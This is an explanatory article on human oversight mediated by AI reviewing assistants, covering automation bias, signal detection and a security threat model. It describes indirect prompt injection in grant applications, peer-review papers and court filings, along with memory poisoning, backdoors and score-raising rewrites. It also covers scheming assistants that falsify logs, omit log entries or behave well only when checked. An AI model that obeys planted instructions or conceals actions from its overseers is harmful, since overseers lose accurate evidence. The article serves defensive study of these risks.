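# Human oversight through an AI assistant that can be attacked

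## What it means to oversee through an AI assistant

In oversight through an AI assistant, a person remains responsible for checking some material but sees most of it through an AI system that summarises it, flags problems or recommends a verdict. For example, a reviewer with 200 grant applications to check by Friday might read the assistant's short summary of each, open the 27 it flagged, and pass the other 173 without opening them. Referees of scientific papers, programmers who approve code, clinicians who check medical data and staff who monitor AI agents can all end up working this way.

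The case has three roles. The applications are the *material*. The applicants have an interest in the result, and a few may be dishonest. The *reviewing assistant* is the AI system between the material and the person. The *accountable human* is the reviewer, who must answer for application 114 if it turns out to be fraudulent, even if nobody opened it.

These roles blur when the material itself comes from an AI system, as when an engineer uses one model to summarise another's logs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating two layers. The task layer holds the job and the AI system that does it or helps with it. In the paper's hospital example, this layer includes software that scores head scans for signs of bleeding and the radiologist who uses the scores. The oversight layer holds the people who watch over that work, such as a senior radiologist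 who audits diagnoses, and any "oversight technology" that supports them, such as software that flags likely misdiagnoses. A reviewing assistant is oversight technology, and it can fail separately from the work it helps to check. The framework's template for documenting an oversight arrangement has a line for this technology's failure modes, with late data as the example.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. It succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A signature alone does not meet that definition. The reviewer's approval of 173 applications without opening them counts as oversight only to the extent that the absence of a flag is good evidence that an application is sound. In the same framework, the relevant cues must be available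 to the monitor, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. A reviewing assistant affects all three steps, because its summary determines which cues reach the reviewer, its flags direct the reviewer's attention, and its recommended verdict already includes an interpretation.

### Supervisory control

Long before language models, engineers used the term *supervisory control* for this sort of work, in which a human monitors an automated process and steps in when needed instead of doing the task by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop on power plants, aircraft and similar systems, explains the term by analogy with an office. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a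 computer takes the place of the staff.

The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five steps. *Planning* means deciding what to hand over to the computer and when to shut it down; the grant reviewer decides which faults the assistant should look for. *Instructing* means giving the computer those plans, here as written criteria. *Monitoring* means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. *Intervening* means interrupting it, which for the reviewer means opening an application and judging it by hand. *Learning* means using experience to plan better next time. Feedback within the monitoring step comes quickly, but feedback from learning to planning is slow, and the grant reviewer may never get it, because nobody learns that application 114 was bad unless someone opens it. Sheridan and Hennessy expect an operator's trust to become more accurate with time, but they assume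 that the system provides reasonable feedback.

Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". That operator sees the passenger directly, but in more elaborate systems the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer" and cannot take in everything that happens. They therefore want the computer to supply the information a decision needs and no more, put it in the most understandable form, raise an alert when something requires attention, and suggest courses of action. These requirements are close to a specification for a reviewing assistant, written four decades before such assistants existed. They also recommend giving operators more than one view, so that some displays show the details of the task and others work through an intermediary, "an honest and trustworthy broker". How much the supervisor relies on the broker depends on how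 trustworthy it seems, which need not match how trustworthy it is. Too little trust also causes problems, since a suspicious operator spends time checking low-level functions and eventually prefers to do the whole job alone.

Not every use of an assistant is supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes a "decision aid" that answers questions and gives advice, but does not count the medical diagnosis aids then in use as supervisory control. In his diagram, the operator gets answers from the aid and separate feedback directly from the process itself. A referee who reads a whole paper and then asks an assistant for a second opinion still has both sources. The grant reviewer has nearly lost the direct feedback and is supervising an automated screening. The same software can serve in either arrangement,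 depending on whether the human still reads the material.

Sheridan measures the "knowledge" in a person or a computer by how concentrated its expectations are. If the world could be in any of 16 states and a decision aid assigns all the probability to one of them, it has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge, even if that state is the wrong one. He treats agreement with the truth as a separate quantity, which he calls calibration. A confident verdict on an application is therefore evidence that the assistant's expectations are concentrated, and the reviewer needs other evidence that they are calibrated.

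### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of what goes wrong in supervisory control. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Citing early vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

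Operators also get worse at taking over, because skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be inexperienced again by the time they have to take control. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve it easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, a reviewer who has read thousands of grant applications may sense that a summary makes a project sound better than it is, but a successor who has mostly read summaries has had little chance to develop that sense.

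The paper's deeper irony is that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure the computer is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" where the computer takes in more factors, faster, than a person can, because the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

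Some of this applies to document review better than the rest. In Bainbridge's hardest cases, operators have a few seconds to deal with a reactor, but she grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure, as a reviewer of grant applications can be. A careful expert may also judge a given application better than the assistant, which doesn't follow fully specified rules that no human could match. The reviewer's task is therefore possible, but it is laborious, because checking a verdict properly requires reading the application, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. Bainbridge mentions a study of this problem by Ephrath, in which performance was worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. The easiest way to avoid the extra work is to stop checking, and most of the vocabulary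 of this field describes versions of that.

### Errors, complacency and vigilance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two kinds of mistake it causes, defined roughly as follows. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it, as when a reviewer approves a fraudulent application 114 because it wasn't flagged. A *commission error* happens when a person acts on wrong advice, as when a reviewer rejects a sound application because the summary falsely states that its budget breaks the rules. Skitka's definition of commission errors covers both people who never checked the advice against other information and people who followed it despite seeing contrary information, so persuading reviewers to open more files would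 help only the first group.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. Rare checks alone don't show complacency, because they may be sensible when a system almost never fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

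*Vigilance* is the ability to keep detecting targets during long periods of monitoring, and the *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection over that time. Separately, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. Reviewers face both problems because they work through long queues in which most items are fine.

### Measuring a check

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for comparing checkers, human or machine, because it can reward a reviewer who catches nothing. If 10 of the 200 applications are bad, a reviewer who approves all of them unread is right 95 per cent of the time.

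Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, avoids this by measuring two kinds of error separately. The *hit rate* H is the share of bad items that the checker calls bad, so the *miss rate*, the share of bad items passed as good, is 1 − H. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of good items that the checker calls bad. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to intervene.

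In the standard model every item produces some amount of evidence that it is bad. For good items these amounts form a bell curve around a low average, and for bad items a bell curve of the same width around a higher one. The checker picks a cut-off and calls everything above it bad. Two numbers then describe the checker:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. If the assistant flags 80 per cent of bad applications and 10 per cent of good ones, then z(0.80) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28, which gives d′ ≈ 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c ≈ −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

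The first number, d′, is *sensitivity*, which measures how well the checker can tell bad items from good ones. A value of 2.12 means the average bad application produces evidence 2.12 standard deviations stronger than the average good one. A checker who guesses scores 0. The second number, c, is the *criterion*, which measures how much evidence the checker needs before saying "bad". At c = 0 the cut-off lies midway between the two curves, and both error rates are about 14 per cent for this sensitivity. At 0.22 the cut-off is a little higher, so the assistant slightly favours passing items, and its miss rate of 20 per cent is twice its false-alarm rate.

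A checker can move the criterion without getting better at telling bad applications from good ones. In the table, d′ stays at 2.12 and only the criterion changes. The counts are rounded and are for 10 bad and 190 good applications.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad items flagged (of 10) | Good items flagged (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 9 | 41 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 19 |
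| 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 6 | 7 |

The middle row shows the reviewer's Friday, with 27 flagged applications, of which 8 are bad and 19 are good, and 2 bad ones among the 173 that nobody opens. The top row catches one more bad application but adds 22 needless flags. Real data are messier than the model, since the two curves may differ in width and z has no finite value when a checker catches everything or nothing. With only 10 bad applications, each one also shifts the hit rate by ten percentage points.

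### Accident and attack

The failures in Bainbridge's paper are faults in plants and autopilots, and nobody chose where they would occur. The same is true of an assistant's ordinary errors. An assistant may do worse on an unusual layout or in an unfamiliar field, but which 2 of the 10 bad applications it misses has no particular connection with how much damage each would do.

An adversary can prepare a fraudulent application so that the assistant will pass it, which makes the application a *targeted item*. One way to do this is *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing text in material that an AI system will read so that the system treats it as an instruction. Security specialists use the term *attack surface* for all the points at which an adversary could influence or disable a system. Here it includes the human check, because whoever controls the summaries can influence a reviewer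 who works from them. Gaube and colleagues count adversarial attacks among the threats to AI systems that are hard to detect, and they list spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's duties. The grant reviewer would have to spot that manipulation using the manipulated system. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but an attacker tries to make the failure hard to notice.

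A targeted item barely changes the usual statistics. If the assistant would otherwise have flagged it, the hit rate for the batch drops from 8 in 10 to 7 in 10, a difference that often arises by chance. Spot checks work better against accidents than against attacks. If the reviewer opens 10 unflagged applications at random in every batch, those checks will turn up about six ordinary misses over 50 batches, enough for a rough estimate of how often the assistant misses something. But a targeted item in a single batch has about a 94 per cent chance of going unchecked. A rate of checking that is adequate for ordinary misses can therefore be far too low to catch one application that somebody has prepared to get past the assistant.

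## How a reviewing assistant can be misled or compromised

A dishonest grant applicant can influence the reviewing assistant only through the application, but a supplier can alter the software and an intruder can take it offline. Security engineers collect such possibilities in a *threat model*, which lists the parts of a system, what needs protection and how someone might attack it. Researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and their academic partners built one for human oversight in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025). They argue that oversight creates a new attack surface, because an organisation that relies on human checkers gives attackers a reason to target them.

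### A threat model of human oversight

The model treats oversight as an IT application and begins with a data-flow diagram, a chart of the parts and the information that passes between them. The oversight personnel are at the centre. The AI system sends them operating data, and they send back interventions, such as a correction or a shutdown command. Users give the AI system inputs, receive its outputs and can report problems to the personnel. Managers give the personnel instructions and receive reports, and an external advisory board supplies guidelines. The remaining part is the "human oversight IT system", which is all the software the personnel need for their duties. It receives operating data from them and returns decision support.

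A reviewing assistant is part of the oversight IT system. For example, when an engineer uses a second model to read an AI agent's logs, the agent is the AI system and the second model is the oversight IT system. In grant review, the applications take the AI system's place.

The diagram also marks five *privilege boundaries*, where rights change, including the right to intervene. They separate users from the AI system, users from personnel, the AI system from personnel, personnel from managers, and personnel from the advisory board. No boundary separates personnel from their own IT system, so the reviewing assistant is on the trusted side with the human reviewer. Its advice reaches the reviewer without crossing a boundary, although it reads text that comes from the other side.

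Next, Ditz and colleagues list the assets to protect. Some are standard in security, such as login credentials, user data, and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. To these they add four conditions of effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues:

- *Epistemic access*: overseers know enough about the system and about the consequences of intervening.
- *Causal power*: they can change what the system does.
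- *Self-control*: they govern their own actions, which fatigue or threats can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly, which a bribe can undermine.

If these conditions are treated as assets, an attack can succeed even when every computer works as designed. A reviewer may have full authority to reject application 114 and be willing to do so, but still lose epistemic access if the summary misdescribes the application.

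The researchers look for threats using STRIDE, an established checklist named after the initials of its six threat classes. The last column of the table follows their analysis, and the grant-review examples are illustrations.

| Threat class | What the attacker does | Example in grant review | Oversight conditions at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity | Logs in as the reviewer and approves an application | Self-control |
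| Tampering | Alters data, software or messages | Changes the assistant's instructions | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Does something forbidden that the records fail to show | Bribes the reviewer, who approves an application and deletes the log entry | All four |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Obtains the assistant's screening criteria | None directly |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unusable | Floods the assistant's server with requests | Epistemic access, causal power |
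| Elevation of privilege | Gains extra rights | Gives an assistant that may only recommend the right to record verdicts | Causal power |

Ditz and colleagues' model is conceptual. They ran no experiment and left practitioners to estimate how easy each attack is and how much damage it would do. They also say little about what happens when the decision support itself gives wrong advice. They mention "amplified oversight", in which AI makes a task simple enough for people to oversee, only as a possible future target, although many reviewing assistants already do this.

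### Instructions in the reviewed material

More people can use indirect prompt injection than any other route of attack. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place content where the assistant will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record, and needs no access to the conversation between user and assistant. Everyone who applies for a grant or writes a scientific paper can place such content, and some paper authors have already used their papers for this kind of attack.

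The human may not see an attack because a file can contain text that software reads but people cannot see. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked two AI assistants for worked answers to a five-question algebra quiz. One version of the quiz also contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Their mathematics was correct, so a teacher who checked only for wrong answers would have found none.

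Courts have faced the same problem. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, has warned that invisible instructions in a brief could bias an AI summary or compliance check without the judge seeing them, according to Techdirt's *prompt injection* coverage. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI tools in court filings. A Connecticut court sanctioned the litigant, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026).

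Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often indirect prompt injections work when they also have to stay hidden, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and also concealed it in its final answer to the user. In one example, a user asks for urgent emails, and the compromised assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which still looks plausible to the user. A log of the assistant's actions usually exists, but it is often too long and complex for a person to inspect.

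About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants saw more of the conversation than a real attacker usually would.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in the company's tests. On a more general benchmark from Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls another model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external benchmark of this kind. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An assistant that runs on an older model lacks these improvements,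 and even a low success rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

A person who distrusts the assistant's summary and reads the original message can still be deceived, because the message may also contain text that targets people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

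### Framing that looks honest

An adversary can also shift an assistant's judgement without giving it instructions. Whoever writes an application or describes a code change decides which reassuring facts to put first and what to leave out. The text may be entirely true and fully visible to the human.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise research on how contextual cues affect AI code review. Shahriar and colleagues added author names, task descriptions and earlier verdicts to code, and these cues influenced all eight models they tested. The cues mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on their ability to tell flawed code from sound code. Other researchers hid real flaws from AI reviewers by crafting the descriptions of code changes. Thornton, however, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a benchmark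 of 100 samples.

If favourable framing raises the grant assistant's threshold for flagging an application, the assistant flags fewer bad applications but also fewer good ones. Honest applicants therefore benefit too and have good reason to write the same way. A suspicious reviewer who opens the file finds a well-presented application and cannot point to anything improper.

The assistant may also make the framing harder to notice by summarising the claims in neutral prose. An experienced reader might recognise salesmanship in the original but miss it in the summary. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a conceptual paper on AI agents in security, Dykstra (2026) warns that a well-written explanation may cause a reviewer to overlook missing evidence.

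### Tampering with the assistant or its supply chain

Changing the assistant itself usually takes more access, either to its training data and parameters or to the software and stored instructions around it. Suppliers, insiders and intruders may have that access. Ditz and colleagues describe attackers who use such access to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour they can exploit once the model is in use. An assistant with a backdoor may handle every ordinary application well, so neither its daily record nor a routine test reveals a fault.

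Some forms of tampering take much less effort. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a software bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that persistently changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises another company's AI service. The bundle does this through prompts and configuration files, without conventional executable code.

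Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts in 60 days to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants so that the assistants would treat particular companies as trusted sources. The attempts came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries. Microsoft did not count how many succeeded, but notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. A successful attempt can bias a recommendation weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

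When an attack targets the assistant's memory or settings, the reviewed material itself may be clean. A reviewer who doubts a verdict and searches the application for hidden text will then find none.

### Making the assistant unavailable

An attacker can take the assistant offline by overloading its server or disabling its network. A complete outage is obvious, but the organisation still has to choose between stopping work and continuing without the check. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye clinic where AI software suggests diagnoses from retinal scans and doctors use other software to evaluate the suggestions. An attack on the clinic's network would disable the doctors' software, but the scanner could keep working by itself, so emergency examinations could continue without effective oversight.

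Without the assistant's help, the grant reviewer would have 200 unread applications and a Friday deadline, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. An adversary who only wants a weaker check can therefore get one without deceiving the assistant.

A partial failure is harder to notice. If the reviewer treats the absence of a flag as approval, they can't tell an application the assistant never processed from one it processed and found sound.

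### An assistant with other aims

The assistant may also undermine oversight without outside help. An AI is *scheming* when it pursues objectives other than those its users expect, and Ditz and colleagues cite research suggesting that current language models can do this. They consider agents that use an overseer's credentials, alter log files to hide forbidden operations, or limit the overseers' ability to intervene.

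A reviewing assistant could mislead an engineer simply by leaving important entries out of its summary of another agent's logs. The summary would still read fluently, with no visible gap. Dykstra considers the risk greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it, which would be the case if the assistant shared an aim with the agent under review. Neither paper measures how often a reviewing assistant does this. A good record on checked items would be weak evidence against it, because an assistant that could tell which items people check might behave well only on those.

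### Hazards outside the assigned task

Assistants also miss things when nobody interferes with them. In a psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow task similarly makes AI models leave out dangers they would otherwise report.

Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios from templates. Each described a lung nodule, the assigned subject, and a separate urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario three times, each time with a different instruction. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to work up the nodule in detail, and the strict one was to address only the nodule. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the urgent finding.

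With the open instruction, the models mentioned it almost every time. With the focused one, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 53 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent and GPT-4o in 8 per cent. With the strict one, none of the four models mentioned it. The two GPT-4o models still completed the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so they would have scored highly on a test of the assigned task.

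One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. The objection is partly persuasive for the strict condition, since anyone who forbids other findings should expect the model not to report them. It is less persuasive for the focused condition, which forbade nothing and resembles an ordinary request.

The effect also appeared with images. Shin made 48 chest images by adding a star or a faint disc, then asked the models either to count ribs or to describe everything. While counting ribs, the GPT-4o models never mentioned the star and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported it in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios with more conspicuous hazards.

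Shin also gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three stronger models. With a focused or strict instruction, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger in its valid answers, although only nine focused scenarios gave usable comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83 to 96 per cent. The omission is therefore avoidable. A second model also recovered every missing finding when Shin asked it to look for omissions. The scenarios were artificial and no clinicians judged the answers, so the exact rates may be different in hospitals. GPT-4o was also about two years old when Shin tested it.

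If the grant reviewer's assistant is instructed to check budgets and eligibility, it may not mention signs of a fabricated track record. An applicant who knows which checks it performs can commit fraud that those checks don't cover, without needing prompt injection.

### Deference to other tools

Many reviewing assistants consult other software and can repeat its errors. Liu and Gao studied this in code auditing, where a language model may receive notes from *static analysis* software, which examines code without running it. They used PrimeVul, which pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. Their study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

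The models audited the same functions with different notes, some of which were true. A *false assurance* claimed that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it was missing. A *false alarm* claimed that a repaired function was missing a check that was there. The models could refute either claim by reading the function.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat detected 75 per cent of vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64 per cent with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67 per cent with true notes to 79 per cent, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication with seven new models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower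 accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

The models often accepted claims that they could have refuted. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When the researchers separately asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79 per cent of the false claims in the alarms and 76 per cent of those in the assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to search for the check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

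The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Some models that flagged most functions anyway showed no drop in the main sample, but one of them, qwen-plus, lost 11 points in a later sample. When Liu and Gao pooled their samples afterwards, deepseek-chat and qwen-plus each lost 8 points. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and the errors of real analysers may be easier or harder to spot.

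This deference can pass a tool's error through the assistant to the human. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that a program checks the length of its input, because the result is out of date or somebody tampered with it. The assistant accepts the report, examines other parts of the code and tells the programmer that it found no problem. The analyser's note cited a line that anyone could inspect, but the assistant's summary doesn't point the programmer to any line to check. At deepseek-chat's detection rates, the assistant would miss 25 of 100 vulnerable functions when given true notes and 36 when given false assurances. A programmer who opened only the flagged functions would miss the same ones.

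Liu and Gao did not test human reviewers, so the last step is an inference from their results and from research on automation bias. If that inference is correct, the programmer may also think that two sources agree when the assistant has only repeated the analyser's mistake.

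## Peer review: authors who write for the referee's AI

Scientific peer review is the best-documented real setting in which people have tried to influence a human check through an AI assistant. Authors want a journal or conference to accept their paper. Referees, who are usually busy researchers, read it and report on its merits, and an editor or conference chair decides. A language model now often reads the paper before or instead of the referee, whether or not the rules allow it.

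Most of the evidence comes from the large AI conferences, which are short of referees. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. ICLR, another conference, allows people to use language models but requires them to disclose it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21 per cent of them as AI-generated.

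### The hidden instructions of 2025

*Positive review only* (Nikkei Asia, July 2025) reported hidden instructions to AI tools in 17 *preprints*, manuscripts posted online before formal review. The instructions, written in white or extremely small text, told the AI to give a good review. Most of the papers were in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States.

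Two other searches gave similar totals. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such preprints on arXiv and none on four other servers. *Nature* also found 18, by authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The searches probably found mostly the same papers, so the totals should not be added.

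Ten of Lin's 18 papers contained only a demand for a positive review, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, including some trivial weaknesses to mention, which could make the review look more balanced to a human reader. Many of the instructions had almost identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. The idea may have come from a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hiding guidance for AI reviewers.

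The authors disagreed about whether the hidden text was wrong. An associate professor at KAIST called it inappropriate and announced the withdrawal of a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it and would draw up guidelines on AI use. A Waseda professor defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where a conference bans it.

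According to that defence, the hidden text is a trap for referees who break the rules. Lin objects that a trap needs only an instruction that exposes the use of AI, such as a request to review a completely different paper. All 18 papers instead contained instructions that would benefit their authors. A favourable review also wouldn't show the authors that an AI had written it, so the supposed trap would rarely catch anyone.

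ICML's *Publication Ethics* page takes the same position. It treats a hidden request for a favourable review as misconduct even where the rules forbid referees to use AI, just as offering a bribe is misconduct even though referees may not accept one. The organisers found a handful of these requests in papers they had already accepted for the 2025 conference. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but did not reject the papers, because the meeting was about a week away. Under the harsher 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, an author can lose all of their submissions over one paper with such an instruction, even if some of the co-authors knew nothing about it.

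Lin regards the count of 18 as a lower bound. Authors have the most to gain from hiding an instruction in the confidential version they submit for review, and they can delete it before posting the paper publicly.

These instructions probably achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of them. The model still listed weaknesses when told to leave them out, and it rated the paper very highly even without the hidden text. In Lin's informal test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

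### How well newer models resist

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from three past conferences, once in the original and once with a hidden instruction to give only a positive review. For the papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, the researchers counted how many scored higher with the instruction and how many reached 8, which they treat as acceptance level. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the three conferences for six of the models.

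| Model | Version from | Score rose (%) | Score reached 8 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–96 | 26–94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13 | 0–8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74 | 63–69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 36–78 | 25–68 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13 | 0–5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79 | 63–71 |

Newer models did not necessarily resist the instruction better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted it, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest of the twelve, raised its score about three times out of four. GPT-5.4 also marked much more harshly. Without the instruction, it scored at least 88 per cent of the papers at each conference below 8, compared with at most 44 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. This harsh marking helps explain why few papers reached 8, but it does not explain why so few scores rose at all.

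Even the resistant models listed fewer criticisms for roughly a third of the papers when the instruction was present. This result is hard to interpret because the number would probably also fall for some papers if the added text were harmless.

Li and colleagues used one fixed instruction in the main comparison, but a determined author could try many. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this literature, describes experiments in which attackers used an AI reviewer's scores to improve their hidden instructions. The improved versions could also work on other AI reviewers. However, models released since May 2026 may resist hidden instructions better than any in the table. When referees choose their own AI tools, conference organisers do not know which of these models the referees are using.

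### Higher scores from rewriting alone

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let an AI agent rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. The agent could also reword the description of the methods without changing the facts, but it could not change the data, figures, equations or results. After each round, it got new AI reviews and kept its changes only if the reviews improved.

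Within eight rounds, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1 per cent of papers gained at least one point. Most papers started in the rejection range, and some crossed the borderline for acceptance. The AI reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025. Revising a paper's account of earlier work or extending the discussion of its results raised scores more than polishing the prose. Attempts to argue away a weakness often backfired, but the AI reviewers sometimes treated a limitation as solved when the new text only discussed it.

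Part of the gain may be deserved, since a paper that explains its contribution clearly is easier to assess. Wang and colleagues note that a higher score for unchanged science shows that presentation affects the AI reviewer, but does not show whether the cause was manipulation or better writing. The gain also depends on selection. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that most studies of rewriting search for versions that score higher. The 75.1 per cent figure therefore applies to a persistent author who can consult the AI reviewer repeatedly, and ordinary rewriting would have less effect.

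Baumann and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary rewriting. They had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers in a single pass, for about 25 cents a paper, and AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Some of the rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so they changed some of the scientific claims as well as the wording. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports an attack that changed only the abstract. When it combined rewriting strategies, the attack succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had first rejected.

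Sensitivity to wording would matter less if AI reviewers also reacted to bad science. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych altered 133 accepted papers. The edits destroyed the support for an important scientific claim in 391 versions and left the reasoning intact in 540. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Rewriting can also affect several reviews of the same paper. Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one human referee does not work on the others, whereas a single rewriting strategy raised scores from several models. In their data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If two of a paper's three referees rely on similar models, their agreement is weaker evidence of the paper's quality than it seems, and an author who has written for one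 model may have influenced both.

### ICML's hidden markers

In 2026, ICML itself hid instructions in papers to catch referees who broke its rules on AI. The conference's chairs explain the method and its results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

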